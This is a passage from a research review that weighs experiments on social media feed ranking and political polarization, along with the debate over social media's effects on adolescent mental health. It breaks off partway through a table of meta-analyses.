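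Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Allcott and colleagues count both as null results. The Facebook estimate had a p-value of 0.049, which would have passed the usual 5% test if it had been their only outcome. But they had rightly committed to correcting for all their main outcomes, because testing many outcomes will produce a few "effects" by luck, and the corrected value was 0.189. The 95% interval for Facebook still runs from almost zero to a reduction of 0.062 SD, so the result fits a small harm from Facebook at least as well as it fits no harm. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that American affective polarization has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, which makes 0.031 SD equal to about a year and a half of growth.

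The finding that drew headlines was that people who left Facebook may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump, which Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) led with. The estimated shift in the two-party vote within the sample was 1.16 percentage points, which is enough to matter in a close election but narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance. Leaving Facebook barely changed how people rated Trump, and based on that change, Allcott and colleagues would have expected less than a third of the measured shift in votes. The result may well be a fluke, so the "may" in Nieman Lab's headline was appropriate.

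According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, the project's experiment on political advertising also found that ads on Facebook and Instagram had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes in 2020.

### Emergency measures during the election

The chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's ranked feed as its control, and that feed changed halfway through. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" changes meant to limit false claims about the election. In September 2024 *Science* published a letter by Bagchi and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, which showed that these measures had reduced misinformation in the control group. Courthouse News reports that views of it fell by at least 24%. Readers of the 2023 paper could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from unreliable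 sources better than a chronological feed does, when part of the protection came from temporary measures. The journal's editors acknowledged in an editorial that the measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

There is a reasonable defence of the paper. The emergency measures began more than five weeks into the experiment, so they cannot account for the results over the whole period. They may also be too small to explain the whole gap between the feeds. If the chronological feed had two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, the measures would have had to cut such content in the ranked feed by 40% to produce that difference alone. If they cut it by 24%, the chronological feed would still have had about a quarter more than a ranked feed without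 the measures. This rough calculation uses minimum figures for two slightly different metrics, and it leaves open how the feeds would compare in an ordinary year.

The letter is about misinformation and casts less doubt on the polarization result. The emergency measures could have hidden an effect by making the ranked feed calmer than usual, and therefore more like the chronological feed. But the two feeds still differed a lot in incivility, and deactivation, which removed the feed altogether, also had an effect of only about 0.03 standard deviations.

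The episode does reveal a weakness in the partnership. Nearly four years passed between the emergency changes and the letter, and the 2023 paper did not account for the changes. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* argues that Meta should not decide when, and to whom, it discloses such measures.

### Three months, one user at a time

Nyhan and colleagues concede that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. They surveyed people between six and thirteen weeks after the change. Even if Facebook caused all of the yearly growth in affective polarization, about 0.02 to 0.03 SD, and a better feed stopped it at once, three months of that feed would prevent only about 0.006 SD. Detecting that with a simple comparison of two groups would take more than 400,000 people in each. An experiment of this length could detect that a feed quickly makes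 people angrier, or that its past effects fade quickly when it is switched off, but not that its effects accumulate slowly.

The volunteers had also used the ranked feed for years before the experiment began. If it had already shaped their opinions, three months of a different feed might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues, who chose for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content, point out that reducing it may do less good than increasing it would do harm. If years of use mattered a lot, one would expect the effects to differ by age or by how long people had been on Facebook. They did not, which is mild evidence against a slow build-up.

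The network-effect objection is the hardest to answer. As Guess and colleagues acknowledged, volunteers with a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked. If Polish parties did turn nastier because Facebook rewarded attacks, their posts reached both the treatment and control groups, and comparing the groups would miss the damage. Deactivation doesn't solve this, since a person who leaves Facebook still lives among its users, watches news coverage that responds to it, and votes for candidates who campaign on it.

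The economist Cunningham (2023) tried to estimate how much of social media's effect the experiments miss. They reduced each participant's own exposure to political content on one platform, and he put the reduction at about 15% for an average of a month and a half before the survey answers. Facebook had also already cut the amount of partisan content by then. He guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or roughly a quarter to a half of the 1.1 SD by which American affective polarization has grown over 40 years. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, he considered the results consistent even with social media having caused all of that growth.

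Cunningham concluded that social media is probably not the main cause of growing polarization, and that the 2020 experiments are not the best evidence for this. Like Facebook in its memo to staff, he pointed out that polarization was growing long before social media, and he added that between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. He estimated that social media accounts for about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, and that cable television and talk radio supply similar shares of the partisan material. His conclusion seems about right, although his multiplier is a guess, and nobody has shown that network effects always make things worse. Outside researchers have since tested some of these explanations with their own feed experiments, run without Meta's help.

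### How Meta and the press presented the results

When the first four papers appeared on 27 July 2023, Clegg wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", and that there was little evidence of meaningful effects on political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. The word "alone" makes the first claim nearly impossible to refute, since hardly anyone claims that Facebook is the only cause of polarization. His second claim goes further than the papers, which showed that certain changes, made for a few months to individual users' feeds, did not shift attitudes by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

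*Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Several of the academics also disagreed with the company's account, according to Tech Policy Press' *The politics of social media research*. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out and delayed it only after Stroud and Tucker protested. In its announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta accurately quoted Wagner on the null results and said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", a more favorable description than Wagner's.

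The press headlines that Wagner recalled included "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics" and a more careful one that said tweaking Facebook was no easy fix for polarization. The computational social scientist Garcia (2023) read the papers much as the second headline did. His article in *Nature*, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took them to show the limits of feed changes as a way to depolarize people. The failure of a remedy is weak evidence about the original cause. A patient who doesn't recover after three months without cigarettes may still have been harmed by smoking. The researchers are partly to blame for the confusion. The title of Nyhan and colleagues' paper calls like-minded sources "not polarizing", although the experiment tested only a reduction in them. Cunningham complained that none of the abstracts stated how large an effect the data had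 ruled out, and most readers can't work out that number themselves.

The team had planned to publish in the summer of 2021. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, preparing the data took much longer than expected, and the Capitol riot of January 2021 extended the project. The first papers came out two years and seven months after the feed experiments ended, and the deactivation study followed in May 2024, three and a half years after the election. By May 2025 the project had published six of its 17 planned papers. Meta had changed how it ranked political posts by 2023, so the feed described in the first papers was no longer quite the one people were using. Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election.

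## Feed experiments on polarization run without platform cooperation

Since Meta's 2020 study, other teams have tested feeds without a platform's cooperation. Most used a browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to a desktop browser. When the volunteer opens X or Facebook, the extension intercepts the incoming posts, sends them to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order a few seconds later. One team used X's option to switch between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Another built its own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design allows this.

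Running experiments without the platforms removes the doubt about who chose the questions, but it is expensive. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They contacted more than 250,000 people to get 9,386 participants and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Their extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

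### What ranking puts in front of people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which appeared in a journal two years later. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would show each user and the first ten that a chronological feed would show. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

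In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users also said that the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. That is several times larger than any effect on affective polarization in Meta's experiments, but the two measures are very different. Milli and her colleagues asked people how a particular tweet made them feel right after they read it, and that reaction may not change how they feel about the other side months later.

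They also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but liked the political ones less (0.18 SD), which weakens the companies' defence that ranking gives people what they want. Ranking by what users say they want has a drawback too. When the team re-sorted each user's tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, mostly because tweets from the other side dropped out. Twitter's own ranking had raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% to 16%, so it did not produce the bubble that Pariser had worried about, though ranking by stated preference came closer to doing so.

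To study the effects of reading a ranked feed for weeks, researchers need to control the feed, since a sample of ten tweets provides little evidence. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) used Bluesky, which gave the researchers that control. *Nature* had the design reviewed before the experiment began, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient outcomes afterwards. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, the team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One was chronological, one copied the engagement ranking of the big platforms, and one reduced the reach of very frequent posters and toxic posts.

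The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Users of the third feed saw less outrage than users of the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more. The effects were mostly on what people saw and what they believed about others. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed to imitate a commercial one.

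### Which values X's ranking amplifies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked beyond anger and hostility to the 19 kinds of human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition, achievement and concern for nature. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, and used a language model they had trained on human ratings to label the values expressed in each post. They then compared the posts available from accounts a user followed with the posts X ranked into the "For you" feed, to estimate which values made a post more likely to appear there.

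X's ranking favoured posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, a group that Schwartz calls "conservation" (a psychological term that covers more than conservative politics). It also slightly favoured posts that expressed independence and novelty. It demoted posts about caring for others, dependability and nature, and, less strongly, posts about status and achievement.

Each user had also answered a questionnaire about their own values, so the team could compare the two orders using a rank correlation. This is +1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

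| Compared with the user's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | +0.30 | about the same | about the same |
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking then moved up the posts that least matched those values. A second, preregistered study again found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats, but +0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore seems reliable, while the correlation for Republicans is close to zero and its sign is uncertain.

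Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values well, but the posts they replied to matched poorly. For Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative (−0.07), presumably because people reply to argue. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, close to the 30 to 1 ratio that Facebook used for long comments in 2018. If the system treats an angry reply as interest, it will show people more posts that anger them. This loop is plausible, but the team did not test it by experiment, and its data on individual behaviour came from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. The main comparison also leaves out posts from accounts that users did not follow, which are a large part of the "For you" feed.

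### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can test whether hostile posts increase polarization by changing how many of them people see and leaving the rest of the feed alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind, run on X in the summer of 2024 and published in *Science* in November 2025. A browser extension passed each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

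Each of the 1,256 participants took part in one of two experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treated users' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, and the treatment lasted seven days.

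Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and users who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Either result alone would be fairly weak, since both intervals nearly reach zero. Together they are more convincing, because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

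In answers to questions inside the feed, removing hostile posts produced a larger gain in warmth (3.24 degrees) and reduced anger and sadness, though those two changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects on warmth to three years or more of growth in American polarization. That comparison may overstate a shift that could have been temporary, since nobody measured the participants again later.

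Beckwith, who summarized the paper for the publisher of *Science*, called it direct causal evidence of the impact of algorithmic ranking. It is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about the other party, but weaker evidence that X's ranking had made the participants more hostile, because they would have seen some hostile posts in any feed. The team did find that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement would tend to promote them. But among political posts, the hostile ones drew no more engagement than the rest. The participants were also unusually exposed to political posts, because the team had excluded people with little politics in their feeds.

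### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X itself used. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one in which some chronological users switched to the ranked feed and one in which some ranked users switched to the chronological feed.

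Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people to the right. The shift was 0.12 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to be sure.

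Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect. The difference on the same index was 0.017 SD (p = 0.45), which implies a confidence interval that rules out a shift back to the left of more than about 0.03 SD. If the ranking had simply been pushing opinions to the right for as long as it was on, they would probably have moved back somewhat.

Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranking changes whom people follow. For example, a hypothetical user, Ana, follows 40 accounts that all post equally often, and four of them belong to conservative activists. She switches on the ranked feed, which also shows posts from strangers, and over the summer she follows six more activists she finds there. Then she switches back.

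| Ana's feed | Share of posts from conservative activists |
|---|---|
| Chronological, before | 10% (4 of 40 accounts) |
| Ranked | 24% (assumed) |
| Chronological, after | 22% (10 of 46 accounts) |

An experiment that starts with Ana on the ranked feed and switches it off compares 24% with 22%, and will probably find no effect on her opinions. An experiment that starts earlier and switches the ranked feed on compares 10% with 24%. The ranking had a considerable effect on Ana, but only the second experiment can detect it.

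Some of the evidence supports this account. X's ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on it. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts. However, the share of people following any conservative account rose only from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people in groups of fewer than 300.

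The two groups may also have differed from the start. Users have to choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older, more educated and more often white. Reweighting the sample for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a dislike of being steered, could still explain part of it. Many of these users had probably seen the ranked feed before they turned it off, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to it rather than of seeing it for the first time.

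Meta's chronological-feed experiment also tested switching the algorithm off, and the X experiment found no effect from doing so either. But X users who were switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several issues, which makes Meta's null result weaker evidence that ranking never affected political opinions. The X experiment casts much less doubt on the claim that ranking left affective polarization unchanged, because users' dislike of the other party did not change whether the algorithm was switched on or off.

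*Nature* published this experiment online on 18 February 2026, ten years and eight days after Twitter launched its ranked timeline. The "decade" is almost exact for the claim that Twitter's ranking moves political opinions, if one counts to an experiment of this kind. The claim that the ranking favours the right could be contested earlier, because Twitter's own researchers published evidence for it in 2022.

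### How to detect 0.03 SD

The Stray experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The team invited researchers to submit better ranking methods, had a jury choose three, and added two of its own:

- Two methods reordered posts with classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. One raised constructive posts, and the other also lowered toxic ones.
- One replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as Texas producing more solar power than California.
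- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- One added news from 95 reliable outlets.

Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the five methods. By the simple sample-size formula, reliably detecting a change that small would take about 21,500 people in each group, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. However, the team surveyed participants up to three times and compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, which reduces the sample needed.

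Suppose Tom rates his own party 60 degrees above the other one, and Maria rates hers 10 degrees above. The 50-degree difference between them is unrelated to the experiment but adds noise to any comparison of single answers. If Tom's gap is 58 after the election and Maria's is still 10, their changes are −2 and 0, so comparing changes removes most of that noise. When first and later answers correlate at r, the variance of the changes is 2 × (1 − r) times the variance of single answers. At r = 0.9 this is 0.2, so a fifth as many people would be enough for the same precision. At r = 0.5 there is no gain. Subtracting the control group's average change also removes the effect of anything that moved everybody, such as the election itself.

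Pooling the five methods also made the estimate more precise. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, was 0.012 SD for the pooled result and 0.017 to 0.019 SD for each method alone. Only adding news (0.044 SD) and raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones (0.042 SD) had significant effects individually. All five estimates were in the same direction, but the methods shared one control group, so this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

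The pooled estimate of 0.027 (standard error 0.012) is fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, but Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. Allcott and colleagues treated a slightly larger reduction among people who left Facebook as a null result. The thermometer gap between the parties fell by 1.5 degrees, from about 40, which was not significant on its own at the 5% level. The weekly questions inside the feed showed no effect, perhaps because few people answered them.

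Even if the effect is real, it shows only that better feeds can slightly reduce hostility. Adding news may calm people even if a lack of news never made them angry. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and the surprising posts, and their well-being and news knowledge did not improve. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X is evidence against the idea that the companies' own rankings already maximize the time people spend.

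### The YouTube rabbit hole

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made one of the best-known accusations against recommendation algorithms. She wrote in the New York Times that after she had watched videos of Trump rallies, YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial to her. She argued that a system built to keep people watching would lead them to ever more extreme videos, an idea that became known as the rabbit hole.

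In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues analysed 72 million YouTube comments and found that many people who had commented on milder right-wing channels later commented on far-right ones. This early evidence was consistent with recommendations having led them there, but they may have been looking for more extreme material anyway.

Later studies gave the theory little support. In 2021 Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which cover the period Tufekci complained about, and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. Viewers of these videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. In 2023 Chen and colleagues reported that the audience for extremist channels was mostly people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who usually subscribed to the channels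 or followed links from other sites. In 2025 Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on their policy views.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, describe as common misperceptions the beliefs that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content and that social media is a primary cause of polarization. Budak is also an author of the Stray experiment, as is Andrew Guess, who led Meta's chronological-feed experiment, so researchers do not divide neatly into two camps.

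The claim that YouTube routinely turned ordinary viewers into extremists now has little support, but it is harder to rule out that recommendations played a part for some viewers. A subscriber may have first met a channel through a recommendation years earlier, and a study that starts later will record only the subscription. The experiments by Liu and colleagues were also too short to capture this. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so nobody outside the company can now test the older system.

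### Why the results differ

The table sets out the experiments that measured feelings about the other party, or something close to it.

| Experiment | Platform and time | Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Ranked or chronological tweets | Ranked tweets made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, right after reading |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranking on or off for seven weeks | No significant change |
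| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | Hostile posts down or up for seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Brady | Bluesky, autumn 2024 | Engagement-ranked or chronological for eight weeks | Users saw their network as more hostile to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings for up to five months | Polarization index down 0.03 SD |

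The studies' findings are most consistent on what content people see. Engagement ranking showed people more political and more heated posts than a chronological feed did on Twitter in 2023 and on Bluesky in 2024. On Facebook in 2020, the ranked feed was more uncivil but less political than the chronological one.

Some of the apparent conflict over attitudes comes from imprecise estimates. The null result for switching on X's ranking algorithm has an interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03 SD on a measure that combines affective polarization with partisanship, so it is compatible with an effect as small as the one in the Stray experiment. The smaller effect in the Stray experiment is also unsurprising because its participants had much less exposure. They spent about eight and a half minutes a day on all three platforms combined, at least on the computers where the extension worked, while participants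 in the Piccardi experiment had their X feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Effects are largest when researchers ask people about a post they have just read, and smaller in surveys days or months later. Opinions on current issues also seem easier to change than feelings about a party. In a 2018 deactivation study, leaving Facebook made people's policy views less polarized but did not significantly change their feelings about the other party. Similarly, on X in the summer of 2023, the ranking shifted views on Trump and Ukraine but did not detectably change affective polarization, so a study that measured only the latter would have missed the political effect.

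Results from one platform transfer poorly to another. Facebook's ranking in 2020 showed users more posts from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did, while Twitter's in 2023 mainly added posts from the other political side. X's ranking favoured conservative posts for both Democrats and other users, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. Their experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking since. X can also change its formula during an experiment without the researchers knowing.

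## The dispute over social media and adolescent mental health

Researchers who study teenagers' mental health have mostly compared the time young people spend on social media with how they feel, rather than changing the order of posts as the polarization experiments did for adult volunteers. Large public surveys cover both, so outsiders can do this without a platform's help, and the argument reached the journals fairly quickly. In 2017 Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argued in her book *iGen* that smartphones and social media were making teenagers depressed. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists then at Oxford, analysed much the same surveys and concluded that the association was too small to justify a change of policy. Researchers could therefore contest the claim publicly within about two years, but they still disagree about it.

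Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and author of the bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024), is the best-known advocate of the view that the harm is large. One of his main critics is Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who reviewed the book for *Nature*. In his reply, *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic*, Haidt counted himself and Twenge among the alarm ringers and Odgers, Orben, Przybylski and the psychologist Christopher Ferguson among the sceptics.

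Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, separate the question of whether ordinary use is safe for a teenager today from the question of whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness. A US National Academies committee reported in December 2023 that its review did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, and Mark Zuckerberg cited this finding to the US Senate in January 2024. The finding concerns the second question, and Haidt and Rausch point out that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individual teenagers.

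### The case for large harm

Haidt's argument starts with timing. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, he writes that an epidemic of mental illness began around 2012 in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Teenagers in these countries were then moving their social lives onto smartphones, and a purely national cause would not explain why the epidemic began in all five at once. Adolescent well-being was also declining before the pandemic. Haidt and Rausch report that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories in PISA, the international school survey.

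In the US government's household survey on drug use and health, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to about 23% in 2019. Among boys it rose from about 4.5% to about 9%. American girls also spend more time on social media than boys, 5.3 hours a day compared with 4.4, and the link between heavy use and depression is stronger among them. But the rise was larger among girls only in percentage points, since both rates roughly doubled.

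The experiments are the most important evidence about cause. If the link existed only because depressed teenagers use social media more, getting people to use it less should not make them feel better. In most of the trials that Haidt and Rausch cite, it did.

Haidt and Rausch also cite young people's own reports. In a Pew survey, 25% of American teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health, while 10% of all teenagers said it helped. A team led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn found that college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. On average, they would have paid to give up the apps if most of their fellow students did too. People may well misjudge what makes them unhappy, especially after years of headlines about social media. Haidt and Rausch reply that social media resembles a food allergy more than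 cancer, because some effects appear within minutes and users can notice the pattern.

Haidt and Rausch also ask readers to apply the burden of proof used in civil trials and decide what is probably true. They argue that children have to wait until 16 for an account if governments wrongly restrict social media, whereas millions of children suffer if governments wrongly leave it alone.

### The case against

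Odgers (2024) wrote in *The great rewiring* that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found no, small or mixed associations. Most of the data are correlational. She argued that studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used the platforms more, or differently. She also cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent association between well-being and the spread of social media.

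The differences between countries are the sceptics' best evidence on the second question. Haidt and Rausch's essay is a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, whose editors are more cautious. In its *Executive summary*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) write that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. Elsewhere, they note, young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults', although social media is equally prevalent. SDSN's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a summary from one of the report's publishers, adds that the largest drops are in English-speaking countries. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), a research group that compares ways of raising well-being, says heavier use in the United States seems to explain only a small part of its gap with Britain.

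A defender of Haidt could reply that the platforms do more damage where teenagers have weaker ties to family and neighbours. That may be right, but social media would then be one cause among several. The PISA figures also suggest a wider decline than the Gallup polls behind the happiness report do, although PISA covers only three years and only 15-year-old pupils.

Odgers wrote that the platforms need considerable reform and that many of Haidt's proposals are reasonable, but she opposes bans, which she expects to fail or backfire. Her *Why I Changed My Mind About Age-Gating and Social Media Bans* adds that age verification would force everyone to hand sensitive data to companies that have failed to protect it. She and Haidt would still disagree about policy even if they largely agreed about the size of the harm. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers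 lack evidence* (2026), the lawyer Paloma Llaneza objects that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on young people and families.

### What surveys show

Orben and Przybylski used three surveys with 355,358 American and British adolescents. Analysts of such data have to choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and what to adjust for, and these choices can change the result. The two researchers ran tens of thousands of defensible combinations and looked at the whole range of results. Digital technology use was negatively associated with well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association, and regularly eating potatoes had one nearly as strong.

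In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed the data, looking only at social media and at symptoms of anxiety and depression, and treating girls and boys separately. The typical association was about −0.20 for girls, which explains 4% of the variation, ten times the earlier maximum. For boys it was −0.04. Haidt and Rausch accuse the sceptics of "blending". Some of the questions counted as well-being asked whether a child shared sweets and pencils or generally did as adults asked. The complaint is fair, since the dispute was not about disobedience, and Twenge had already singled out girls and depression in 2017.

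Results also differ when researchers pool many surveys. A 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with a combined measure of well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Ferguson and three colleagues pooled 46 studies of young people and found no clinically relevant link between time spent on social media and mental health problems, and no meaningful difference between the sexes, according to Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*.

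Comparisons between heavy and light users look more alarming. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Haidt and Rausch calculate a ratio of 2.65 for girls, compared with 1.22 for poverty and 2.45 for sleeping under seven hours. The overall correlation can still be low, because most teenagers fall between the extremes and differ less. These ratios are not adjusted for bullying, sleep or family circumstances.

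Following the same children over time helps to separate cause from consequence. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy social media use predicted later symptoms. In a large American study of child development, increases in use came before increases in depression, and another analysis of the same data found that earlier symptoms did not predict later use. Haidt and Rausch also dispute Odgers' sources, saying that one of the three studies she cited did not measure time on social media and that another found effects in both directions. But in a footnote they mention a 2025 study in which use did not predict later symptoms in girls or boys. The claim that causation runs only from depression to use now looks weak. Use still might not cause depression, because a third event, such as losing a group of friends, could raise a girl's use first and her symptoms later.

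### Before and after a platform arrives

Facebook opened to one college after another from February 2004. In a 2022 paper, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered rollout to compare the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of poor mental health rises by 0.10 SD at a college with Facebook and by 0.02 SD at one without it in the same period. The method attributes 0.02 SD of the rise to whatever was affecting students everywhere and the remaining 0.08 SD to Facebook. Their actual estimate was 0.085 SD. Fixed differences between colleges don't bias this estimate, but it would be biased if mental health was already worsening faster at the colleges that got Facebook early.

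Other economists have used the spread of fast internet connections in the same way. Haidt and Rausch list four such studies, from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. All four found that mental health worsened after the connections arrived, especially among young people and women. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, on American broadband between 2000 and 2008, which attributed the improvement mainly to a better local economy. Fast internet brings much besides social media, so this evidence, though broad, is an imprecise measure of social media's effect.

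### Leaving for a few weeks

In the 2018 deactivation study, people who left Facebook for four weeks reported well-being 0.09 SD higher than people who stayed. In 2025, researchers published the results on emotional state from a much larger deactivation study run with Meta in 2020. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The Instagram finding fits Haidt's theory, but the Facebook finding does not. Neither study included anyone under 18.

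Several teams have pooled the results of the many smaller trials that asked volunteers to cut back on social media. Ferguson published the first widely discussed review. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) followed, and the newest is a 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*. Positive numbers in the table mean that people felt better after cutting back.

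| Review | Trials | People | Outcome | Pooled effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | | Mixed | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Well-being | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
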